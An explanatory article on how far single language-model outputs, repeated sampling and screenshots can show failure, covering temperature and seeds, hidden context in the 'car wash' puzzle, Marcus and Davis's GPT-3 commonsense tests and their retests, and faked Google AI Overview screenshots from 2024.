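# Single outputs, repeated sampling and screenshots as evidence of language model failure

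## How one output is sampled and what it can show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text partly by random draws, so the same question can get a sensible answer and then an absurd one a minute later. The public hears about many of their failures through a single answer, often in a screenshot, and people disagree about how much one answer shows.

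One example is a screenshot in which a chatbot advises someone who wants to wash a car to walk to the car wash, because it is only 50 meters away. The advice is useless, since the car has to get there too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon user named Kevin, who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and got "walk" from all four. A discussion on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, skeptics on social media took the answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all, while defenders blamed the testers for an unclear question.

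A screenshot like this may be fake, it may leave out text that would change its meaning, or it may show an answer that the model almost never gives.

The first two doubts can arise even when nobody is lying. Jo works on InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program that runs on Claude, and the follow-up paper *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes two such cases. In March 2026, InterviewMate responded to the car-wash question with a wrong answer that the model had not generated for that question. A faulty text comparison had matched "should i walk or drive" with "tell me about yourself", because both are 22 characters long, and the program displayed a stored answer. A screenshot of that screen would have been authentic but would not have been evidence about Claude. In a later test, the output opened with "Short answer: Walk.", then noted that the car has to be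 at the wash, and ended by recommending the drive. A screenshot of that output could show a failure or a success, depending on whether it was cropped to the first line or left that line out.

The third doubt depends on how a model arrives at one answer out of the many it could give.

### From scores to a completion

Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, puts the average English token at about four characters and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens. To write each token, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. The text from one run on one prompt is called a completion.

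The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or concentrates the random choice. Suppose, for illustration, that only "walk" and "drive" are in play and that "walk" has the higher score by 2. The odds in its favor are then $e^{2/T}$ to 1. At temperature 1 that is about 7.4 to 1, and the draw splits 88/12. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to about 55 to 1 and the split is 98/2. At temperature 2 they fall to 2.7 to 1, which gives 73/27. "Walk" stays ahead throughout; the temperature changes how often the runner-up gets through. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software simply takes the likeliest token every time, although hosted models still vary somewhat at that setting,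 as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can settle a whole answer. If the first word determines whether the answer recommends walking or driving, and the split is 88/12, then about 12 runs in 100 will open with the less likely recommendation, and the explanation that follows will usually support it. Jo explains the "Short answer: Walk." output this way, saying that InterviewMate's instructions put the conclusion before the reasoning that would have corrected it.

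Repeating a failure ideally means using the original temperature, but by late 2026 outsiders often could not set it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets a temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Google tells developers moving to its recent Flash models to remove the setting from their code. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default of 1. A replication reruns the same prompt in the same setup to see whether the failure recurs, and for these models it has to use whatever default temperature the developer has set.

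### Seeds and hidden context

A computer's random draws usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws each time. In the 88/12 example, the software might pick a number between 0 and 1 and write "walk" if it falls below 0.88. With the same seed, it picks the same number, and it writes the same word if the probabilities have not changed. In Cohere's *predictable outputs*, two requests for a random word with seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia".

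Providers generally promise less than that. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to developers who fix the seed and every other parameter, and provides a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that answers may still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match. The seed option may also be withdrawn. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and another lacks it.

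Even a seed that works perfectly addresses only one of the three doubts. If a failure recurs every time under seed 42, the output is very probably genuine, but the failure may occur under one seed in three or one in ten thousand.

The doubt about completeness has more to do with hidden context, which is text that shaped an output but that its reader does not see. It includes the system prompt (instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), stored memory, earlier turns of the conversation and retrieved pages. Jo measured how much hidden context can matter by changing only the system prompt. The visible question (with the car wash now 100 meters away), the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the temperature (0.7) stayed the same. One version of the prompt described the user and said where the car stood. Another asked for an answer in four steps, Situation, Task, Action and Result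 (STAR), which made the model write out the purpose of the trip before recommending anything. In the follow-up, Jo tested the STAR instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, once in the original ten-line prompt and once inside the system prompt of more than 60 lines that InterviewMate used.

| Model | Hidden context | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
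| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Expert role | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All of these plus simulated retrieved text | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ten-line prompt with role and STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate prompt, first candidate profile | 0 of 20 |
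| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate prompt, second candidate profile | 6 of 20 |

Someone who saw only the question and answer could not tell these setups apart, yet "Claude fails the car-wash question" is true of only some of them. Jo's starting point had the same problem. The first study began because InterviewMate had once answered "drive" where every standalone model answered "walk", but the follow-up concedes that this observation was not reproducible and that the prompt had since grown.

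The model version is also part of the setup, and versions are retired. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its interface on November 30, 2026, which removes the most direct way to rerun the first six rows. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in the IBM article, thinks the puzzle no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. That seems too broad, since *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) still describes walking as the usual recommendation of mainstream models such as Gemini and DeepSeek. But if Danilevsky is right about some models, a correct answer from an updated model is evidence about the update, and the old screenshot may still be genuine.

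### Existence claims and rate claims

A screenshot's value as evidence also depends on the claim it is used to test. Existence claims are about whether a system ever produces some output, and rate claims are about how often it does so in a stated kind of use. One genuine failure, with its context known, refutes the claim that a system never fails in that way, however many correct answers follow. The same failure is very weak evidence against the claim that the system rarely fails in that way, because rare failures still occur sometimes.

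Some harms are so serious that it matters whether a model can cause them at all, however rarely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study, among other things, whether a model will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and point out that even a single failure of this kind can be catastrophic. Replying that the output was unrepresentative does not address that danger. For a failure such as bad advice about a car wash, a user deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often it happens.

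People easily confuse the two claims, and a test of 53 models shows how. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* ran the question through the gateway of Opper, a company that routes requests to many models, with no system prompt and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". On one call per model, 11 were right. Wunderlich then called each model ten more times. Of those 11 models, 5 were right all ten times, 2 were right eight times, GPT-5 seven, Kimi K2.5 five, Sonar Pro four and Perplexity's Sonar zero. Of the 42 models that had failed the single call, 10 were right at least once in the ten, and GLM-4.7 was right six times.

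Wunderlich lists the 33 models that gave no correct answer in ten runs under "Never Got It Right" and concludes that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Ten runs are too few to show that a model cannot produce the correct answer. Sonar is on the list, but it had correctly answered "drive" in the single-call test a few paragraphs earlier, and one success is enough to refute the claim for that model.

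Critics of the puzzle asked for a comparison with people, which requires knowing how often both people and models answer correctly. Opper had the data firm Rapidata give 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% picked "drive", the correct answer. Enough people answered wrongly that a screenshot of one such answer would have been easy to find.

### The failure probability and what runs reveal about it

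A claim about how often a single prompt produces a failure is a claim about the failure probability $p$, the chance that one completion of that prompt, in that setup, shows the failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability and define it as the expected share of sampled outputs with the behavior in question. Nobody observes $p$ directly, because one output shows only whether the failure occurred that time, and $p$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Jones and colleagues find many prompts for which it is below 1 in 100 but not zero.

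The definition needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and that rule can be hard to write. Jo's first scoring program searched answers for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed an answer as ambiguous if it discussed both, so it reported a success rate of 0% in all conditions. When Sonar Pro picked "drive" in the Opper test, its stated reason was that walking burns calories, and that producing those calories pollutes more than a short car trip. Whether this answer passes depends on whether the test measures the choice or the reasoning.

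With the rule fixed, the arithmetic is short. One run avoids the failure with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure probability | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
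| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |

A tester who runs a prompt 100 times will miss a 1-in-1,000 failure nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. A skeptic who tries a screenshot's prompt five times, gets five good answers and calls the screenshot a fake has therefore shown very little, unless the poster claimed that the failure was common.

The same formula, read backwards, tells a tester what a clean record is worth. Ask which value of $p$ would leave only a 5% chance of no failures in $n$ runs. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives a $p$ of roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in $n$ runs puts $p$ below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Jo describes the 100 correct answers out of 100 as "perfect accuracy". By the rule of three they are compatible with a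 failure in every 34 runs or so. They are still a real improvement on the 20 out of 20 that came first, which left room for a failure probability of up to 14%. The five models that Wunderlich calls the only reliable ones, on ten correct answers each, could be failing a quarter of the time. (The rule is rough for so few runs; the exact bound is 26%.)

Small samples are better at detecting large differences. Jo got 17 correct runs out of 20 with the STAR instructions and 6 out of 20 with facts about the user, a gap too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation. Jo's significance test gives a $p$-value of 0.001 (a different quantity from the failure probability).

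Suppose a tester sees exactly one failure in 100 runs. The natural estimate of the failure probability is 1%, and the 95% interval around it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true probability were at the lower end, 100 runs would produce one or more failures only about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would produce one or none about as rarely. The two ends differ by a factor of roughly two hundred, so the tester cannot yet tell whether the failure is fairly common or very rare.

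If someone announces a prompt, runs it once and gets a failure, that single result is quite informative. The same method puts $p$ above 2.5%, because a rarer failure would be unlikely to appear on the only try. Many people make this inference, without the numbers, when they look at a screenshot. It would be sound if the prompt in the screenshot had also been announced beforehand and run only once.

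### Why the interval fails for a viral example

The interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand and counted every outcome. A viral example satisfies neither condition. Many people tried many prompts an unknown number of times, and hardly anyone posts a chatbot's correct answers.

If 10,000 people each ask a chatbot the same question once, and the probability $p$ of a failure is 1 in 1,000, about ten of them will see the failure, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. If $p$ is 1 in 2, about 5,000 will see it. In both cases somebody will almost certainly have a screenshot to post, and the one that reaches a wide audience will look the same, so it cannot help to show which value of $p$ is correct. With more runs, much rarer failures also become likely to appear. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with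 deployed models that process billions a day. A one-in-a-million failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three million runs of a prompt.

A single persistent user can produce the same effect. If a prompt has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each time, someone who reruns it until it fails has an even chance of seeing a failure within 69 tries. If the failure comes on the 69th try, a screenshot shows only that try, and readers can't fairly estimate the failure rate unless the poster also reports the 68 good answers.

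Prompts are selected too, since $p$ differs from one prompt to the next and the questions that spread are the ones a model gets wrong. Wu and colleagues documented this kind of selection when they built a benchmark of 1,145 questions modeled on the car-wash puzzle. Each question hides an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, under distracting numbers. They tried candidate questions on a strong model and accepted those that it failed and that read naturally. When the model noticed the trap, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. On the finished set, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues state that they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use, so these figures don't show that leading models miss everyday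 absurdities about half the time or more. The large number of questions doesn't remove the effect of selection. Readers can allow for that effect because the selection is described, which is not the case for the similar selection behind a viral post.

A viral failure can still be common. In Wunderlich's test, 42 of the 53 models gave the car-wash answer on the first call, and most of those gave it again on all ten further calls. The Opper runs could establish how common the answer was, which Kevin's post could not, because Wunderlich took the question as given, set the number of calls and reported all the results. The rates apply to Opper's setup, a forced choice with no system prompt, and the chatbot in a screenshot may well have had a different setup.

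## GPT-3's commonsense errors, 2020–2022

People were already arguing about single outputs in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published some of its absurd continuations as evidence that it had a poor grasp of the world. Enthusiasts replied that the pair had used bad prompts or settings, and two years later added that a newer version got most of the same prompts right. Marcus and Davis released all their results, not just the absurd ones, so anyone can check how far the outputs support either side.

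### The 157 tests

OpenAI never gave the two critics direct research access, though Marcus recalls in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that OpenAI's Greg Brockman promised them an invitation in 2020. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, presented six failures. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 gave as the reason that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, then moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

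*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full record of the tests, lists 157 runs, which Marcus and Davis graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Nearly every prompt was run twice, once at temperature 0 and once at the settings Summers-Stay preferred: a temperature of 0.7, sampling restricted to the more likely tokens, and a repetition penalty.

Marcus and Davis themselves call these totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those that the game handled well, without counting them.

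Comparing each prompt's two runs is more informative than comparing the totals. The 75 prompts run at both settings (a few are near-duplicates) divide by grade as follows.

| Graded a success | Prompts |
|---|---|
| At both settings | 18 |
| Only at temperature 0 | 27 |
| Only at the randomized settings | 5 |
| At neither | 25 |

For 32 of the 75 prompts, the verdict depended on which run a reader saw. These include two of the six published failures. In one, GPT-3's output at temperature 0 was that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a success. In the other, the output shown in the article involves sawing a door in half to get a wide table into the living room, but an output at the randomized settings involved taking the table apart. The article links to the full list but does not mention either success.

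### Presence and absence

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been experimenting with GPT-3 since June 2020, objected to this way of testing. Branwen argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model may fail because the prompt is unclear or lacks examples of what the user wants, or because the settings are wrong for the task. A failure on one prompt therefore doesn't show that other prompts would fail, and Branwen thought the important question was whether any prompt would work. Branwen also pointed out that AI Dungeon was a poor stand-in for GPT-3, since its makers had retrained the model on adventure stories and altered its inputs behind the scenes. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the prompts that had failed on AI Dungeon, nearly half of the runs succeeded.

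The GPT-3 successes that the public saw had also been selected. In a 2020 forum discussion, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a user called skybrian listed ways casual testers fool themselves. They retry until they get a good answer, trim the text where it goes wrong, and share the interesting transcripts but not the boring failures. Readers then upvote the best of the shared transcripts. Participants suggested reporting the number of retries, keeping the rejected answers, including some failures, and trying several wordings of each prompt. One wanted a share button that published the settings along with the output.

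A reply in the same discussion argued that bad prompts and settings distort the picture more than cherry-picking does. Cherry-picking can make a model that succeeds once in 100 tries look as if it always succeeds, while a bad setup can make a model that would almost always succeed almost always fail. For example, if a wrong word is slightly likelier than the right one at a crucial point, temperature 0 selects the wrong word every time, although random sampling would select the right one in almost half of the runs. Rerunning the prompt at that setting will reproduce the failure every time without revealing how often random sampling would succeed.

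Branwen's principle is logically correct, but a success proves knowledge only if luck is an unlikely explanation. Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 could solve the cranberry problem when they reworded it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. Random guessing would solve that version half the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that GPT-3 knew the answer. The prompt may also help the model, as Jo's instructions did when they made Claude write out the purpose of the trip to the car wash. In that case, a success shows that the model can solve the problem with that help.

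Applying the principle strictly also has a drawback, because nobody can try every prompt and so no number of failures would prove that a model lacks an ability. Failures on many sensible prompts, at several settings, still make the ability less likely.

A single output is better evidence that a model can produce harmful text than that it lacks an ability. Marcus cites a test by the company Nabla in which a simulated patient asked GPT-3 whether to kill themselves, and GPT-3 answered, "I think you should." One authentic output like this is strong evidence that GPT-3 can encourage suicide, provided that nobody dictated the words to the model. Showing that GPT-3 cannot reason about juice is harder, because it requires proving an absence. Anyone who uses Branwen's principle to defend a model against charges of inability also has to accept that a single output can show the model is capable of harmful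 behavior.

### Reliability as the test

Marcus and Davis expected the objection that a different prompt might have worked, and granted in the article that some wording would often get the right answer out of GPT-3. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Someone who can recognize the successful wording already knows the answer. They doubted whether anyone could rely on GPT-3, and its best performance is irrelevant to that question.

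Their own results depend heavily on this choice of standard. GPT-3 handled 50 of the 75 paired prompts (67%) if one success is enough, but 18 (24%) if it has to succeed both times. More runs per prompt could only have widened the gap, since each new run could produce a first success or a first failure.

The tests showed that GPT-3 could not be trusted without checking. But its reliability depends on how often it makes errors, and that rate cannot be estimated for ordinary use from prompts chosen for their difficulty, like those in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

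Marcus argued in a later reply that the specific prompts did not matter, only whether the general phenomenon would replicate. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Two skilled people searching all day could find many failures even in a model that rarely fails, so a win would be weak evidence about its reliability. Marcus acknowledged that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" than with GPT-3. A better bet would have been on the number of failures per attempt, using prompts chosen in advance.

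### Retesting only the failures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander reran the six published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 for *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He judged four of the answers clearly right: tasting the juice to see whether the mixture was any good, taking the legs off the table, saying that a customer's clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and saying that cigarette ash had spoiled the lemonade. He gave half credit for an answer about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, and none for one about a birthday present. He argued that the failures Marcus cited kept disappearing within a year or two as language models grew, so they were poor evidence of a permanent limit.

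Four out of six sounds like a large improvement on zero out of six. But the zero was guaranteed, because Alexander retested only prompts that Marcus and Davis had published as failures. Suppose that the newer version was no better than the old one, and that each prompt had an even chance of coming out right on any run. Of the 64 equally likely patterns of six results, 15 have exactly four right answers, 6 have five and 1 has six. The chance of four or more is therefore

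$$\frac{15+6+1}{64} = \frac{22}{64} \approx 34\%$$

About a third of the time, a model that had not improved at all would have done as well as the one Alexander tested.

The chance of success on each prompt may be lower than one half, since prompts a model has failed once are probably harder than average. If so, four right answers would be better evidence of improvement. But two of Alexander's four successes were on the cigarette and table prompts, which the 2020 model had already got right at its other setting.

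Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, object that Alexander "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". They removed repeats from the whole set and reran the remaining 80 prompts once each at temperature 0.7, counting 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. On the six prompts Alexander had used, they got three successes where he had found four, because they graded the model's new answer, that the juice would not taste great, as flawed.

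They describe the overall change in success rate, from 45% in 2020 to 50% in 2022, as a slight improvement. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. With 157 runs in one group and 80 in the other, the standard error of the 5-point difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from a decline of about 9 points to a gain of about 18, so the totals are compatible with either no progress or substantial progress.

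Marcus took the rerun as a sign that Alexander's result "may have been a fluke". But the 45% success rate from 2020 averages two settings at which GPT-3 performed very differently. It succeeded in 48 of 82 runs at temperature 0 (59%) and in 23 of 75 at the randomized settings (31%). The 2022 runs were all randomized, at the same temperature of 0.7, so the fairer comparison is between 31% in 2020 and 50% in 2022, a gap of about two and a half standard errors.

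Comparing the results prompt by prompt also shows improvement. Of the 74 prompts with a randomized result from both years, 19 went from wrong or flawed to right, and 5 went the other way. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Some doubt remains, because Davis and Marcus knew which version they were grading, the other settings had changed, and they had originally picked prompts on which a relative of the 2020 model failed. Still, their data support Alexander's claim of improvement better than his own six prompts do.

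Davis and Marcus also looked for prompts that had got worse, which Alexander's method could not reveal. Their example was "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-3 correctly gave the number of frogs as seven in 2020, but gave 5 in 2022. They are right that a new version can lose abilities that an old one had, since developers aim to improve average performance, but this case doesn't establish a loss. The 2020 answer came from a run at temperature 0 and the 2022 answer from a single random draw at 0.7, so the newer version may have answered "seven" in most other draws. Twenty more runs would have largely settled the question.

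### Suspicions of patching

A prompt that fails in public may later succeed because the model has improved overall or because somebody fixed that one answer. The economist Gary Smith suspected the second. In January 2022 he reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. On March 18 he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. Then he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 did not give a definite answer, but a day later it recommended the match. OpenAI had disclosed that it hired about 40 contractors to label data, and Smith concluded that they were correcting bad answers by hand, some of them overnight.

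An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company hired copywriters to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The contractors had helped to produce training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Such training can improve answers to many questions at once, which would explain the change between January and March. The overnight change was probably a difference between two samples from the same model. When someone else generated several answers to the campfire question, some recommended the match and one said that either a match or a bat would do.

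Alexander had a better check for patching. He reran an earlier set of Marcus's prompts, on which GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2 had failed, and tried a similar example for each one. If OpenAI had fixed only the published prompts, GPT-3 should have done well on those and badly on the similar ones, but he found no sign of that. Marcus replied that specific examples might still have entered the training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. Results from single runs can differ by chance, so running both sets of prompts repeatedly would make this check stronger.

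### Rewording and newer models

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a forum user gave it the 15 prompts that Alexander had rerun, nine from the GPT-2 set and six from the GPT-3 set, and it answered them all correctly. Other users objected that these well-known prompts were probably in its training data by then. One of these users reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

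Marcus and Davis's complaint about GPT-3's sensitivity to wording has stayed relevant longer than their prompts. In 2020 they encountered an extreme case, in which GPT-3 at temperature 0 got a simple subtraction problem about jurors wrong because the prompt ended with an invisible extra space. It answered correctly when the space was removed.

Some newer models still lose accuracy when questions are changed in ways a human reader would barely notice. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

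| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each of these figures comes from the worst alteration of its kind. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they cannot fully separate the effect of wording from random variation.

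A small change in the average can hide many changes in individual answers, because a rewording can correct some answers and make others wrong. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore proposes counting the two kinds of change separately. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measures an overall rate. It asks models what they would deal with first in a given situation and, across 262 reworded prompts, finds no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made the choice under study, although it cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares individual answers instead. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, then relabeled them under three rewordings of its instructions. Each time, between 11% and 16% of the labels changed, though some of those might also have changed on a rerun with the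 original wording.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They collected several wordings of each benchmark question, used other models to check that the wordings had the same meaning, and measured the share that a model answered correctly, which they call the question's accessibility, $A$. The chance that the model answers at least one of $k$ random wordings correctly is $1-(1-A)^k$, and the chance that it answers all of them correctly is $A^k$. The first formula has the same form as the one for seeing at least one failure in repeated runs.

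If a model answers a question correctly in half of its wordings, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right, which is all Branwen's standard requires. It has a 3% chance of getting all five right, as Marcus and Davis's standard requires.

Whether a model must succeed on every wording of a question or on just one often decides which model looks better. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly the same average accessibility, the two standards ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B was 10 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B when the models had to succeed on all five wordings and 9 points behind when one was enough.

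For the median model, success depended on the wording for 37% of MMLU questions and 55% of questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The figure was between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of tool use. Most of the models in the study are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these shares may be lower for the strongest systems.

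To test whether random sampling could explain the variation, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

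A tester who tries to replicate a failure from a screenshot by retyping the question from memory is running a different prompt, which may have a different failure probability. A good answer to that prompt is weaker evidence against the screenshot than a good answer to the original words. Rewording is useful after the tester has repeated the exact prompt, because a failure that also appears in most paraphrases is likely to affect people who ask the same thing in their own words.

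## Google's AI Overviews and the faked screenshots of 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the search results. Within about a week, screenshots of bad overviews had spread widely on social media. One overview recommended mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one rock a day, which came from a satirical article in The Onion. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) covered both, along with false claims in other overviews that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president and that Andrew Jackson graduated from college in 2005.

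The article originally also reported a result that recommended jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. On May 24 the newspaper issued a correction, citing a Google spokeswoman who said the result was faked and had never appeared. After the correction, Quartz still listed the bridge answer among the viral AI Overviews, just before reporting Google's statement that overviews like it never existed.

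The fake was easy to believe because it resembled the real answers, even citing a Reddit user. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* acknowledged that many of the most viral screenshots were fake but treated this as beside the point, since almost any result seems plausible once Google has recommended eating rocks. That is a fair complaint about Google, but real absurd answers also make fakes more convincing, which is a reason to check screenshots more carefully.

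### Faking an answer in the browser

A user can make such a fake in a desktop browser, without editing an image. The browser displays a web page from its own working copy, and it includes tools that let web developers change this copy. A user can right-click a sentence in a search result, choose "Inspect" or "Inspect Element", and type something else in its place. The browser then shows the new words in Google's font and spacing, beside Google's real links. Nothing changes on Google's servers, so reloading the page brings back the original, but a screenshot taken before the reload shows the invented answer.

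Examining the image cannot expose a careful fake of this kind. Image analysts look for signs of pasting or retouching, such as mismatched fonts or uneven compression, but there are none here because the browser drew the false sentence the same way it drew everything around it. An expert could correctly conclude that nobody had altered the image file, even though Google never gave the answer it shows.

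In the bridge case, the evidence of fakery came from outside the picture. A fact-checking note that users attached to a post on the social network X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), names the user who made the image and says they used Inspect Element. Another, in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), also blames the original poster. Both notes link to the Times correction, which relies on Google's spokeswoman. Much of the public case against the screenshot therefore depends on Google's own statement.

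Google's denial of the bridge answer is probably true, although the company had an obvious interest in making it. Google admitted to the glue and rock answers, which were also embarrassing, and if the bridge answer had been at all common, other users could have contradicted the denial with screenshots.

### Uncommon queries

Google called only some of the examples fake. Lara Levin, the spokeswoman, told the Times that many came from uncommon queries, and that others were doctored or were ones Google "couldn't reproduce". In a later blog post, Google said people had faked dangerous results about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, and encouraged anyone who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves.

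Google's reply that the queries were uncommon answers a claim about how often the failures occur. How often a failure occurs in everyday use depends on how often people ask the question and how often the system then fails. Google gave evidence only about how often people ask, writing that practically no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread.

The failure probability may have been high for someone who did ask about eating rocks. Google explained that few web pages discuss the question seriously and that a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website. The pages that a search retrieves are part of the overview's hidden context, and with so few available, repeated searches would tend to retrieve the same satire. Platformer's writer ran a search and got an overview recommending one to three rocks a day.

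Platformer also objected that some of the failed queries were ordinary. People do ask how to get cheese to stick to pizza and which religion a president belonged to. Even if each query is rare, rare queries may be common when taken together, and Google mentioned the "many novel searches" that millions of users bring. The rarity of a few viral queries therefore doesn't show that failures are rare overall. To show that, Google would have to sample from all the queries people make.

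### What 20 clean searches show

Google's advice to run the search oneself is sensible, but how informative the test is depends on the outcome. If another person's search produces the same strange answer, the screenshot is almost certainly genuine, since editing a page in one's own browser does not change anyone else's results. Platformer confirmed the rock answer this way on its first search.

A search that produces a normal answer is harder to interpret. If a reader repeats the query 20 times, the chance of never seeing the failure is $(1-p)^{20}$, where $p$ is the probability of failure on each run. This assumes that the runs are independent and that Google has changed nothing since the screenshot.

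| State of affairs | Chance of 20 clean searches |
|---|---|
| Screenshot is fake and the answer never occurs | 100% |
| Genuine, failure probability 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| Genuine, failure probability 1 in 100 | 82% |
| Genuine, failure probability 1 in 10 | 12% |
| Genuine, failure probability 1 in 2 | about 1 in a million |

The 20 searches almost rule out a failure that occurs half the time, but they do little to distinguish a fake from a genuine failure that occurs once in a thousand searches, because 20 searches would very likely show no failure in either case.

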